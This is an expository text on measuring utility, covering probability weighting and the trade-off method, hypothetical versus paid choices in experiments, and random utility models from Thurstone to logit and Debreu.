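An interviewer who ignores probability weighting will get the wrong utility curve. Suppose a woman's utility is proportional to money and she weights probabilities in the typical way. She will value a two-thirds chance of £100 at £51, so the interviewer will set u(£51) at 0.67 and conclude that her marginal utility falls. If he asks about a one-third chance instead, she will say £33 and her utility will look linear.

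Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility theory can greatly overstate how much of people's caution comes from diminishing marginal utility. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximised expected utility, she would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Few people are that cautious, so something other than the shape of u must explain much of their reluctance to take small bets.

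Weighting cannot explain everything. Hershey and Schoemaker designed their test so that an agent who weighted probabilities would pass it. If such an agent is indifferent between £25 and a 50% chance of £100, she will name 50% when asked what chance of £100 matches £25, whatever her weighting function w. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, may explain the gap. When the sure sum is fixed, a respondent may think of it as already hers. Suppose losses count double for her and her utility is otherwise proportional to money. She will then give up £50 for a gamble between £0 and £100 only if her chance of winning is at least two-thirds, so her utility for £50 will appear to be 0.67 instead of 0.5. Wakker and Deneffe mention another possible cause, that people asked to state a probability pay more attention to probabilities and so dislike the risk more.

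### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe proposed a way to measure utility without knowing the weights. The interviewer fixes a probability p and two small reference prizes, r and R, with R the larger. For some larger prize x, he asks what prize X would make these gambles equally good:

- X with probability p, otherwise r
- x with probability p, otherwise R

Writing w for w(p), the respondent's indifference implies that

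w·u(X) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(x) + (1 − w)·u(R),

and therefore

w·[u(X) − u(x)] = (1 − w)·[u(R) − u(r)].

The interviewer cannot yet say how large either difference is, because he does not know w. But he can repeat the question with a different prize y in place of x, keeping p, r and R the same. If the respondent now names Y, then w·[u(Y) − u(y)] equals the same right-hand side as before. The weight cancels, leaving

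u(Y) − u(y) = u(X) − u(x).

He starts each question from the previous answer and so obtains a standard sequence. The procedure resembles the one that measured bread with eggs, but here he uses the improvement from r to R in the prize the respondent gets if she is unlucky to measure steps in the prize she gets if she is lucky.

For example, suppose the interviewer uses a two-thirds chance and reference prizes of £0 and £25, and she answers as follows.

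| Two-thirds chance of this, otherwise £25 | As good as a two-thirds chance of this, otherwise £0 |
|---|---|
| £100 | £225 |
| £225 | £400 |
| £400 | £625 |

The sums £100, £225, £400 and £625 are equally spaced in utility, so her marginal utility is falling. Her answers fit u = √x if she gives the two-thirds chance a weight of one half, but the interviewer did not need to know that weight. Someone with the same utility who weighted the chance at two-thirds would answer £156.25, £225 and £306.25, which are smaller steps along the same curve.

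Asking the first respondent to compare a sure amount with a gamble would mislead an analyst who assumes expected utility. She finds a sure £306.25 as good as a two-thirds chance of £625 and otherwise £100. The analyst would therefore place £306.25 two-thirds of the way up her utility scale from £100 to £625, when it is really halfway.

Ramsey's method does not avoid the problem, because it works only if people give equal weight to both prizes in an even-chance gamble. Wakker and Deneffe point out that people on average give the better prize less than half the weight. The die that Davidson and colleagues used, marked with nonsense syllables, would not detect this, since a subject could favour neither syllable and still underweight the better prize whichever syllable it was paired with.

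### What the method assumes

The trade-off method requires the weight to stay the same throughout the sequence. In rank-dependent theories, a prize's weight depends on whether it is the better or the worse one, so the reference prizes must both be worse than every prize being measured, or both better. In prospect theory, those prizes must also be all gains or all losses. The probability can be unknown. The interviewer can even say that a prize will "probably" result, provided the respondent understands the word the same way each time.

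If the weight changed with the size of the prize, the method would give the wrong curve. Someone who became more pessimistic about a two-thirds chance as the prize grew would demand ever larger steps, and her marginal utility would appear to fall faster than it does. To check for this, the interviewer can find another pair of reference prizes that gives the same first step and see whether the later steps are the same too.

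Theorists still disagree about how the weights work. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger reported experiments in 2020 that they took to refute rank dependence. They proposed weights that do not depend on rank, together with an aversion to complexity. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) replied that the experiments had measured rules of thumb instead of preferences. The trade-off method could work whichever side is right. Its derivation holds even if the two weights do not sum to one, and any dislike of complexity should cancel if the two gambles are equally complex. That dislike may not cancel in certainty questions, because a sure amount of money is simpler than a gamble.

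A more practical difficulty is that errors build up along any standard sequence. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, their variances add up, and the typical error in the ninth mark is three times that in the first. The sequence may also run out. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude four people from their survival experiment because no length of life was long enough to serve as their last mark. A respondent can also avoid thinking by adding the same amount each time, which makes her marginal utility look constant. In Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments, 16 of 81 subjects answered this way.

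### What it found

In their survival experiment, Wakker and Deneffe used reference outcomes of two and five years and did not tell subjects the exact probability of having either disease. The average sequence for the 41 usable subjects was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so the steps grew from 5.3 years to 8.4. On this scale 11.3 years has a utility of 0.25, compared with 0.31 from certainty questions and 0.54 from probability questions.

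In a second experiment, 36 usable subjects chose between investments whose returns depended on a foreign election. With the whole range scaled to 1, the three intermediate marks were at 0.24, 0.48 and 0.73 for money, and at 0.23, 0.46 and 0.70 for years of life. Constant marginal utility would put them at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. In certainty questions, people had seemed more averse to risk with years than with money. Because the utility curves were similar, Wakker and Deneffe attributed this difference to departures from expected utility.

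Once the interviewer has a utility scale, he can use it to measure the weights. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, developed a two-step procedure for this that assumes no particular formula for the utility or weighting function. If the respondent finds a sum halfway up the scale as good as a 60% chance of the top prize and otherwise the bottom one, her weight for 60% must be one half. Abdellaoui found diminishing marginal utility for gains, while each further loss hurt less than the one before.

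*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) offers a shortcut for interviewers who have only certainty or probability questions, which is to correct the answers using existing estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion. In the paper's experiment, this removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question. The correction uses typical values, so it may still be wrong for a particular person.

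### Do choices and judgements give the same scale?

Probability weighting also suggests a different explanation for the choices of Ben, who values every pound equally but is cautious about risk. Under expected utility, only a curved u can explain them. But if he gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of one quarter, a straight-line utility also explains why he accepts £25 in place of an even chance of £0 or £100. The trade-off method would then recover the straight line, which agrees with his direct judgements about changes.

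Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, tested whether the two kinds of scale agree. Their subjects were 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, 47 of whom gave usable answers, and the prizes were hypothetical. Starting from 5,000 francs, the experimenters obtained six steps by the trade-off method, using a one-third chance and reference prizes of 1,000 and 2,000 francs. They then asked each student directly which further increases would be as important as the first step. The averages, in francs, were as follows.

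| Mark | From choices between gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Abdellaoui and colleagues concluded that choices and judgements gave the same utility, but the agreement is looser than that. Every judged mark after the first is higher than the mark from choices, the last by 12%. Between the first step and the sixth, average marginal utility falls by about a third in the choices and about half in the judgements. They think subjects gave too much weight to the first step because it was the standard for every judgement, and the two rates of decline are closer without it. But answers varied so much between students that a sample of 47 could easily miss a moderate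 difference, and tests on individuals were inconclusive.

They also fitted the curve u = xʳ. Marginal utility is constant if r is 1 and falls faster as r gets smaller. The median r was 0.77 for choices and 0.64 for judgements, so doubling a sum lowers marginal utility by about 15% on the choice estimate and 22% on the judgement estimate.

Both tasks involve matching one increase with another, so students might have used the same rule of thumb for both. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore also asked 34 of them certainty questions. Questions with a one-third chance gave a median r of 0.88, close to the earlier results. Questions with a two-thirds chance gave −0.33 under expected utility (with u = −xʳ, since r is negative), which would mean that doubling a sum lowers marginal utility by 60%. When the researchers replaced two-thirds with 0.51, its typical weight in earlier studies, the median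 rose to 0.77. They had not adjusted this weight to fit their own data, so the result is good evidence that weighting caused much of the discrepancy.

Correcting for probability weighting made the scales agree less in another task, in which the students stated the probability that would make one gamble as good as another. The scale inferred from these answers already partly disagreed with the others under expected utility. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggested that stating a probability had biased the answers, and noted that the data were noisier. They mentioned this result in the 2005 version but left it out of the discussion published in 2007.

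### Is there a rational agent inside?

An economist can use u and w together to predict what someone will choose. An adviser might instead use only u and recommend whatever has the highest expected utility at the true probabilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues intended corrected utilities for this kind of advice, which assumes that probability weighting is a mistake the person would want to avoid.

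Suppose the respondent with utility √x can choose between £350 for certain and a gamble that pays £625 with probability two-thirds and £100 otherwise. She will take the £350, because the gamble is worth only £306.25 to her. Without her weighting, the gamble is worth £400 under the same utility function, so the adviser will tell her to gamble, though it is not obvious that he knows what she wants better than she does.

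Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of reconstructing what people would prefer if they reasoned correctly. They argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants. Economists who reason this way describe the mechanisms in the shell but assume the inner agent is rational, without explaining its psychology. The experiments on probability weighting do not explain it either, because the fact that w and u together fit many choices is not evidence that the respondent would maximise expected u if w were removed.

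*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* turns the objection into an impossibility result. It distinguishes approaches that require a person's true preferences to be the same in every context from approaches that defer to her judgement. The two can conflict if, for example, the respondent thinks certainty is worth paying for, since consistency then favours the gamble while her judgement favours the £350.

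The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the criticisms of preference purification and distinguished his own view from it. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he did not fully endorse purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences are those that would make her attitudes coherent, and this does not require a second reasoner inside her.

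This answers the charge about psychology, but coherence alone does not determine which preferences to attribute to her. Someone who chose A and D in Allais's example could become consistent by changing A to B or D to C. The adviser needs a reason to prefer one of these revisions.

He could let her decide. Wakker and Deneffe recommend showing people their inconsistencies and asking them to resolve them, and Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed their correction for cases where this is impossible. But she may still choose not to follow expected utility. If she sees both calculations and still takes the £350, √x may correctly describe how her marginal utility falls, but the adviser cannot tell from its expected value which gambles she wants.

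## Do hypothetical answers match choices with real consequences?

Much of the evidence in the previous section came from hypothetical choices. Wakker and Deneffe's subjects did not undergo the operations they chose, and the students at Cachan never received any francs. This would not have troubled Frisch, who held that his interviews only had to be possible in principle. But anyone who wants to measure an actual person's utility needs to know whether that person would choose the same way if the choice had real consequences.

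### Hats, shoes and overcoats

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone was the first to draw a person's indifference curves from their answers, in an experiment he ran at the University of Chicago in 1930 and published in 1931. The economist Henry Schultz suggested the idea, according to Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004). Thurstone reported results for one subject, a research assistant whom he described as having "a very even disposition". He started from a bundle such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes and asked her to compare it with more than 200 other combinations. On a graph, he marked the combinations she preferred with a plus and the others with a minus. He then drew a curve between the two regions, ignoring some answers that fell on the wrong side.

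The curves fitted the formula

u = k₁ log x₁ + k₂ log x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods and k₁ and k₂ are their weights. The logarithms come from Fechner's law, a psychological rule about how sensation grows with a stimulus. Thurstone tested the formula by using two pairs of goods to predict a third. Suppose her answers give shoes twice the weight of hats, and overcoats four times the weight of hats. Overcoats should then have twice the weight of shoes, so she would need four times as many shoes to make up for losing half her overcoats. When he asked her about shoes and overcoats, her answers agreed well with his predictions.

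In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled picturing utility as the height of a surface above a floor, with one good measured along each edge. Horizontal slices through the surface are indifference curves, and vertical slices should follow Fechner's law. But his subject's choices, like any ranking of bundles, determine only the horizontal slices. The choices support diminishing marginal utility only if we assume, as Thurstone did, that the utility of hats and shoes together is the sum of their separate utilities.

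The economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman had a different complaint in 1942. They argued that answers about imaginary goods were not evidence of conduct, because in a satisfactory experiment the subject must "give actual reactions to actual stimuli". They also doubted that an experiment with real goods would work. If a child had to eat whichever combination of candy and ice cream he picked, the experimenter would have to offer the combinations day after day, and the child's tastes would change before there were enough observations to draw a curve.

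### Eggs, bacon and French pastries

Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to avoid this problem in 1951 by asking many people a few questions each. At Columbia University, 67 students ranked three combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon, and 54 of them took part again a month later. Rousseas and Hart combined the rankings into a single map of indifference curves. This assumes that the students had the same tastes, although some of them ranked the same combinations differently. The rules required each student to eat everything he chose, but the paper never describes anyone eating, and Moscati concludes that these choices were probably hypothetical too.

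Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda used real goods in an experiment published in 1969. Seven students in Los Angeles drew indifference curves for money and pens, and for money and French pastries. The experimenters then picked a bundle at random. A student received that bundle if it lay above his curve, and the bundle he had started from if it lay below. Drawing the curve in the wrong place could leave him with the bundle he liked less, so he had a reason to draw it honestly. The students had to eat the pastries on the spot. Their curves for pens sloped downwards and never crossed, as the theory requires. In the pastry experiment, three students drew curves that ran together at one end, which violates transitivity.

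MacCrimmon and Toda showed that a paid experiment was feasible. But to find out whether hypothetical choices are misleading, an experimenter has to ask the same question with and without real consequences.

### Ten gambles at four scales

Holt and Laury (2002) compared hypothetical choices between gambles with choices for real money in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Each subject chose ten times between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both gambles gave a 10% chance of the better prize. That chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safer gamble the first four times and then switches, while a more cautious person switches later.

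Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the riskier gamble paid $346.50 or $9. The table shows the average number of safe choices made by subjects who chose both for imaginary prizes and for cash.

| Scale of large prizes | Subjects | Small prizes, real | Large prizes, hypothetical | Large prizes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
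| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising the prizes made people much more cautious when the prizes were real, but made almost no difference when they were imaginary. Of the 93 subjects in the first row, 44 chose more cautiously for cash than for imaginary prizes, and only 7 chose less cautiously.

To see what this does to a utility curve, we can use the elasticity of marginal utility, which is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when the amount of money rises by 1%. If expected utility holds and the elasticity is constant, five safe choices imply an elasticity between 0.15 and 0.41, and seven imply one between 0.68 and 0.97. Doubling a prize would then lower marginal utility by 10–25% according to the first answer and by 38–49% according to the second. (Whether caution about gambles measures marginal utility at all is a separate problem,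 which affects paid and unpaid answers alike.)

Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that the subjects always chose for large real prizes after choosing for small real prizes and large imaginary ones. In their own experiment, people made an average of 5.3 safe choices for small prizes. For prizes ten times larger, they made 6.4 if they had played for small prizes first, but 6.0 if they had not. The order of the tasks therefore accounted for about a third of the rise. In a follow-up, Holt and Laury (2005) gave 168 new subjects only one list each. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money.

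For small prizes, paid and unpaid answers were nearly the same. Fitzgerald's *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) reviews several recent experiments that also found no significant difference in average risk-taking, including one that used Holt and Laury's list. But Fitzgerald warns against concluding that payment doesn't matter. Even if paid and unpaid answers agree on average in one situation, they may change differently when the situation does. This is a serious problem for a utility scale, because its curvature depends on how answers change from one sum to another. Holt and Laury's unpaid answers roughly matched the paid choices for $2 but not for $180. The unpaid answers suggest that the elasticity is the same at every scale, while the paid choices imply that it rises.

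### Five months' income in Nairobi

Experimenters can rarely afford large prizes, so they often have to choose between small real stakes and large hypothetical ones. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested which is the better guide to choices with large real stakes by offering Allais's lotteries to 955 students in Nairobi. The top prize was either 500 Kenyan shillings or 50,000 (about $400, or four to five months' income for a typical participant). The table shows how many chose the safer lottery in each pair.

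| Prizes | Chose A over B | Chose C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 15% | 5% |
| Large, hypothetical | 48% | 17% |
| Large, real | 56% | 32% |

Choices over large hypothetical prizes were a better guide than choices over small real ones, but people still took more risks when the prizes were hypothetical. Nearly twice as many people chose C over D for real cash as for hypothetical prizes, and under expected utility that choice implies sharply diminishing marginal utility.

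The Nairobi results also bear on whether Allais's paradox depends on the money being imaginary. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 83 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the paradox a fragile finding that is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical. But in Nairobi the gap between the two columns, which should be zero under independence, grew from 10 to 24 percentage points as the real prizes increased. With large imaginary prizes it was 31 points, not significantly different from 24. People violate independence even when they play for months of income, so the violations in the previous section are not just careless answers to questions with nothing at stake.

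### A shift or more noise?

Hypothetical choices can shift people's answers in one direction or make them more erratic. A shift is harder to deal with when building a utility scale. Suppose a woman would accept £25 in place of an even chance of £0 or £100 if the money were real, but says £36 when it is imaginary. If all her other answers fit the same, straighter utility curve, they will be consistent and pass the interviewer's checks, and asking her again won't help. If someone's answers instead scatter around £25, some will fail the checks, so the interviewer will know there is a problem and can reduce the error by repeating the questions and averaging the answers.

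Random answers can also look like a change in risk aversion, but they cannot explain much of Holt and Laury's result. A person who ticks their list at random makes five safe choices on average. If she would make seven for real money, answering carelessly makes her look less risk-averse than she is. But to bring the average down from 7.2 to 5.3, about six in seven subjects would have had to answer at random. Nearly all of those subjects would then have switched back and forth between the gambles, and only 8–10% of subjects did so with hypothetical prizes, slightly fewer with real ones.

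Economists have usually expected payment to reduce noise. Fitzgerald cites an older survey of 31 studies, in nearly all of which real stakes brought answers closer to what the theory predicted. But Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people to divide a sum between themselves and someone else, and found that the unpaid answers were less scattered. Fitzgerald also finds less scatter in unpaid answers in an experiment on buying yogurt, where people were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would buy when they did not have to pay. Yes-or-no answers vary less as they approach unanimity, so less scatter doesn't necessarily mean that people thought harder.

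### What people say they would pay

The yogurt experiment is an example of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. This bias is especially large when researchers ask what people would pay for public goods such as environmental protection. Fitzgerald cites meta-analyses from 2001 and 2005 that put the overstatement at 35% to 200%. The lower figure is a median from James Murphy and colleagues, who found a few studies with much larger gaps.

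If people overstated every amount they would pay by the same proportion, the ratios between their answers would still be correct. A woman who would pay £30 for one improvement and £20 for another might say £45 and £30, and the ratio would still be 1.5. But if she would pay £20 for each, and overstates the first by 35% and the second by 200%, she will say £27 and £60, and the second will look more than twice as valuable as the first.

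Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this bias. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1999) warned people about it before they answered, which brought hypothetical votes on charitable contributions into line with real ones. When John List (2001) tried a similar warning in auctions of sports cards, it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered patients a diabetes programme and found that a warning did little, but that counting only the patients who said they were definitely sure they would buy removed the bias. A more realistic setting may not be enough. Some participants in the yogurt experiment shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket, and in Fitzgerald's reanalysis this made no significant difference to the bias.

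### Gambling with a lifetime's income

No experimenter can pay out the largest stakes, so Robert Barsky, Thomas Juster, Miles Kimball and Matthew Shapiro (1997) used hypothetical choices to measure attitudes to risk in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. They asked more than 11,000 people to imagine having a job that guaranteed their current income for life. Respondents then said whether they would leave it for an equally good job with a 50% chance of doubling their income and a 50% chance of cutting it by a third. Those who said yes heard the same question with a possible cut of a half, and those who said no heard it with a cut of a fifth.

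If expected utility holds and the elasticity of marginal utility is constant, each answer puts limits on that elasticity. When the elasticity is 2, for example, utility can be written as −1/x, where x is income as a multiple of current income. The gamble with a cut of a third is then worth ½(−1/2) + ½(−3/2) = −1, the same as keeping the present job, so anyone who refuses it must have an elasticity of at least 2.

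| Largest cut the respondent would risk | Share of respondents | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None of those offered | 65% | Above 3.76 |
| A fifth | 12% | 2 to 3.76 |
| A third | 11% | 1 to 2 |
| A half | 13% | Below 1 |

People who accepted more risk in these questions were more likely to smoke, drink, go without insurance and own shares. The relationships were statistically significant, but the answers explained only a small part of the differences in behaviour. One reason is that the answers were noisy. When some respondents answered the questions again in a later interview, enough of them changed category that Barsky and colleagues had to correct for the noise.

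These correlations suggest that the questions can rank people roughly correctly from cautious to bold. They do not confirm the elasticities, because if everyone's true elasticity were half what the table implies, the same people would still be the boldest and would still smoke more.

Estimates from other methods give reason to doubt the survey's numbers. An elasticity of 3.76 means that doubling someone's income lowers the marginal utility of money by 93%. Ben Groom and David Maddison (2019) combined several British estimates and got an elasticity of about 1.5, which implies a fall of 65%. Their evidence came from saving, insurance purchases, income tax schedules, demand for goods (with Frisch's assumption of additive utility) and reported life satisfaction, not from hypothetical choices. A later meta-analysis by Daniel Acland and David Greenberg (2023) reached a similar figure, about 1.6.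 These methods have their own problems, since they rely on assumptions such as separability, but most Americans in the survey gave answers far outside this range.

The wording may be partly responsible. Respondents had to give up a secure job to take the gamble, so anyone who dislikes change or feels losses strongly would refuse it, even if their marginal utility falls very slowly. For this reason, later versions of the survey asked people to choose between two new jobs.

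Hypothetical answers are most useful for questions about order and pattern, such as who is more cautious or whether people violate independence. They also seem adequate for estimating the average response to small gambles. They are a poor guide to how much someone would pay for a public good or how fast her marginal utility falls over large sums. Adjusting every answer in the same direction would not fix this, because Holt and Laury's subjects were too bold when the large prizes were imaginary, whereas the Americans who imagined gambling with their income seem, if anything, too cautious.

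## Can the randomness in repeated choices supply the scale?

Mosteller and Nogee built their utility curves from the prizes that players accepted half the time. The other acceptance rates may also be informative. A player who accepts one bet 95% of the time and another 60% presumably finds the first more attractive. If choices become more consistent as the gap in utility grows, an agent's inconsistency could show the size of the gap.

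### Thurstone's law

Three years before he asked his assistant about hats and shoes, Thurstone worked out a theory of inconsistent answers in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). His examples were judgements such as which of two handwriting specimens is better. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions vary around a usual value S, with a standard deviation σ that he called the discriminal dispersion. The observer judges specimen 1 better whenever it makes the higher impression at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

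S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1. It is 0 for 50% and 0.61 for 73%. The correlation r measures how much the two impressions rise and fall together, as they might when the observer is in a generous mood.

If each pair of specimens can have its own r, every new proportion adds a new unknown, so there are always more unknowns than equations. With a single r for all pairs, five specimens are enough, since they give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that r is zero and all the dispersions are equal. The gap between two specimens is then 1.41·x₁₂ times the dispersion.

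Economists use the same idea in a random utility model, where an agent picks the option with the highest sum of utility and a random error.

### The logit formula

The best-known random utility model replaces the normal distribution with one that gives a simpler formula. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and Duncan Luce developed it into a theory of choice. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden extended it to choices among many options, and economists soon used his model for many kinds of consumer choice, as *Probabilising the consumer* recounts. The probability that the agent picks A over B is

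p(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(A) − u(B)]/σ),

where σ now measures the size of the errors. If we take σ as the unit of utility, the gap u(A) − u(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p).

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case, so each gap is about 1 on a logit scale. The gap between A and C should then be about 2. Since adding gaps means multiplying odds, she should pick A over C at odds of about 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. If she does so only 75% of the time, no logit scale fits her choices.

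This test needs a lot of data. With 100 answers for each of the first two pairs, sampling error alone gives the prediction a range of about 79% to 93%. A person who answers the same question 100 times may also start repeating answers she remembers, which would make her answers no longer independent.

A good overall fit can be uninformative too. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone's model, the psychologist William Revelle warns that the program's index of fit is practically perfect even for random rankings. In random data, every option wins about half the time, and the model can reproduce that very well by giving all the options nearly the same scale value.

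### Other errors, other gaps

The size of the gaps depends on how the errors are distributed. The table shows the gaps that three distributions imply for a series of options, when the agent picks each option over the next 73% of the time. "Rectangular" means an error is equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits.

| Steps between the options | Logit | Normal | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
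| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The predictions for choices between options two steps apart are so similar that an experimenter would need thousands of answers to distinguish the distributions. But the scale depends on which distribution is assumed. If someone picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the utility gap between A and B is 4.6 times the gap between B and C under the logit formula, 3.8 times under the normal distribution and 3.2 times under the rectangular one.

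For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the impressions of a specimen normally distributed, so he did not regard the normal distribution as an assumption. He said this definition could be tested, because the spacing that works for one specimen must also work for neighbouring specimens. He thought a rectangular distribution would fail this test badly, and suggested that experimenters try other shapes.

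In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Debreu showed that one need not choose a distribution at all if there are enough options. Write p(a, b) for the probability of picking a over b, with p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1. His main condition, for any four options, is

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d).

This must hold if probabilities rise with utility gaps, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) is equivalent to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Debreu also assumed a kind of continuity. If the agent picks a over b 60% of the time and a over d 80% of the time, then for any frequency in between there is an option c such that the agent picks a over c exactly that often. Together these conditions guarantee a utility function whose differences are in the same order as the choice probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero.

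The proof resembles the earlier ones for comparisons of changes, with "picks more often" in place of "is a greater improvement". If each option in a series is chosen over the previous one with the same frequency, the series forms a standard sequence, with equal utility gaps between neighbours. The curve linking utility gaps to choice probabilities can then be derived from the data, whereas with only a handful of options the analyst has to supply it.

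As with comparisons of changes, a scale of ratios would fit just as well. Bradley and Terry wrote their formula as p(A, B) = v(A)/[v(A) + v(B)], where v is e^u if σ is 1. In the example with two frequencies of 73%, v is 1 for C, 2.7 for B and 7.3 for A. But there is less reason to prefer u here, because we know only how often the agent picked each option, and she has never told us that the two steps are equally good improvements.

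### Errors of different sizes

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone examined the principle that two gaps are equal if people notice them equally often, and found that it holds only if impressions of each item vary by the same amount. He imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Measured in units of the standard deviation of impressions of A, the standard deviation is 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C. The usual value of B is 1 unit above that of A, and the usual value of C is 1.5 units above that of B. Judges would choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B equally often, although the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first.

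Testing the scale might not reveal this. An analyst who assumed equal dispersions would predict that judges choose C over A 86.6% of the time, which is close to the true figure of 84.5%. Thurstone's later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for deciding when the data require unequal dispersions. For choices between gambles, unequal errors are likely, because a gamble with three prizes is harder to evaluate than a sure sum.

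If the errors are the same size for every option, their size affects only the unit. If tiredness doubles an agent's σ, every measured gap halves and the ratios stay the same. For the same reason, the size of the errors cannot serve as a common unit for comparing people. Someone who chose more consistently would appear to gain more from everything, so Pigou's transfer from rich to poor could look harmful only because the rich person chose more consistently.

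The scale disappears as the errors vanish. An agent who never makes a mistake picks the better option 100% of the time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so we can infer only the order of the options from its choices. The method therefore works best for agents who are moderately inconsistent. This is a serious limitation for measuring the marginal utility of money, since hardly anyone picks £100 over £200, or £200 over £300.

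### Easy to tell apart, or much better?

The example of money suggests a more basic doubt. A person will pick £101 over £100 practically every time, but the extra pound may hardly matter to her. The choice is easy because she can see at a glance which option is better.

Leonard Savage suggested an example of this kind. A boy cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle, and picks each about half the time. If a bell is added to the bicycle, he still picks the pony about half the time, so by the logit formula the bell adds almost no utility. But when he chooses between a bicycle with a bell and the same bicycle without one, he takes the bell every time, so by the same formula it adds an enormous amount. His choices also violate Debreu's condition, so changing the error distribution won't help.

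Thurstone's full law can account for the boy's choices. Whatever makes the bicycle seem more attractive today does the same for the bicycle with a bell, so the errors in his two impressions almost cancel. Suppose each impression has a standard deviation of 1, the bell adds 0.05, and r is the correlation between the errors. He then picks the bicycle with the bell 51% of the time when r is 0, and 99.98% of the time when r is 0.9999. An experimenter can therefore infer the gap in utility from the frequency of choices only if he already knows r. He can avoid options that share features, but then he has to judge which options are different enough.

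The problem changes again when the answers come from many people. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone applied Case V to a group in which each person judged each pair once. A 73% majority could come from a mixture of people who each always follow a fixed ordering. The frequency would then measure how much they disagree, whether each of them cares a great deal or very little. Thurstone thought the step from one observer to a group was less certain for things like handwriting, where prejudices for or against a particular feature may split the judges.

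### Adding errors to expected utility

Gambles avoid the difficulty with sure sums because people do hesitate between gambles. Many economists have therefore added random errors to expected utilities and estimated risk aversion from the resulting probabilities. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that this method can go badly wrong.

Their example offers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The agent's elasticity of marginal utility, ω, is constant, so her utility is x^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω), or log x if ω is 1. Without errors, she takes the gamble if ω is below 0.19 and the $5 if it is above. But if we put the expected utilities into the logit formula with σ = 1, a more risk-averse agent does not always take the gamble less often, as the following probabilities show.

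| Elasticity ω | Fall in marginal utility when money doubles | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87% |
| 0.32 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 22% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 97% | 44% |

Above an elasticity of about 0.75, greater risk aversion makes the agent more likely to gamble. If she takes the gamble a third of the time, an interviewer cannot tell whether her elasticity is 0.32 or 2.

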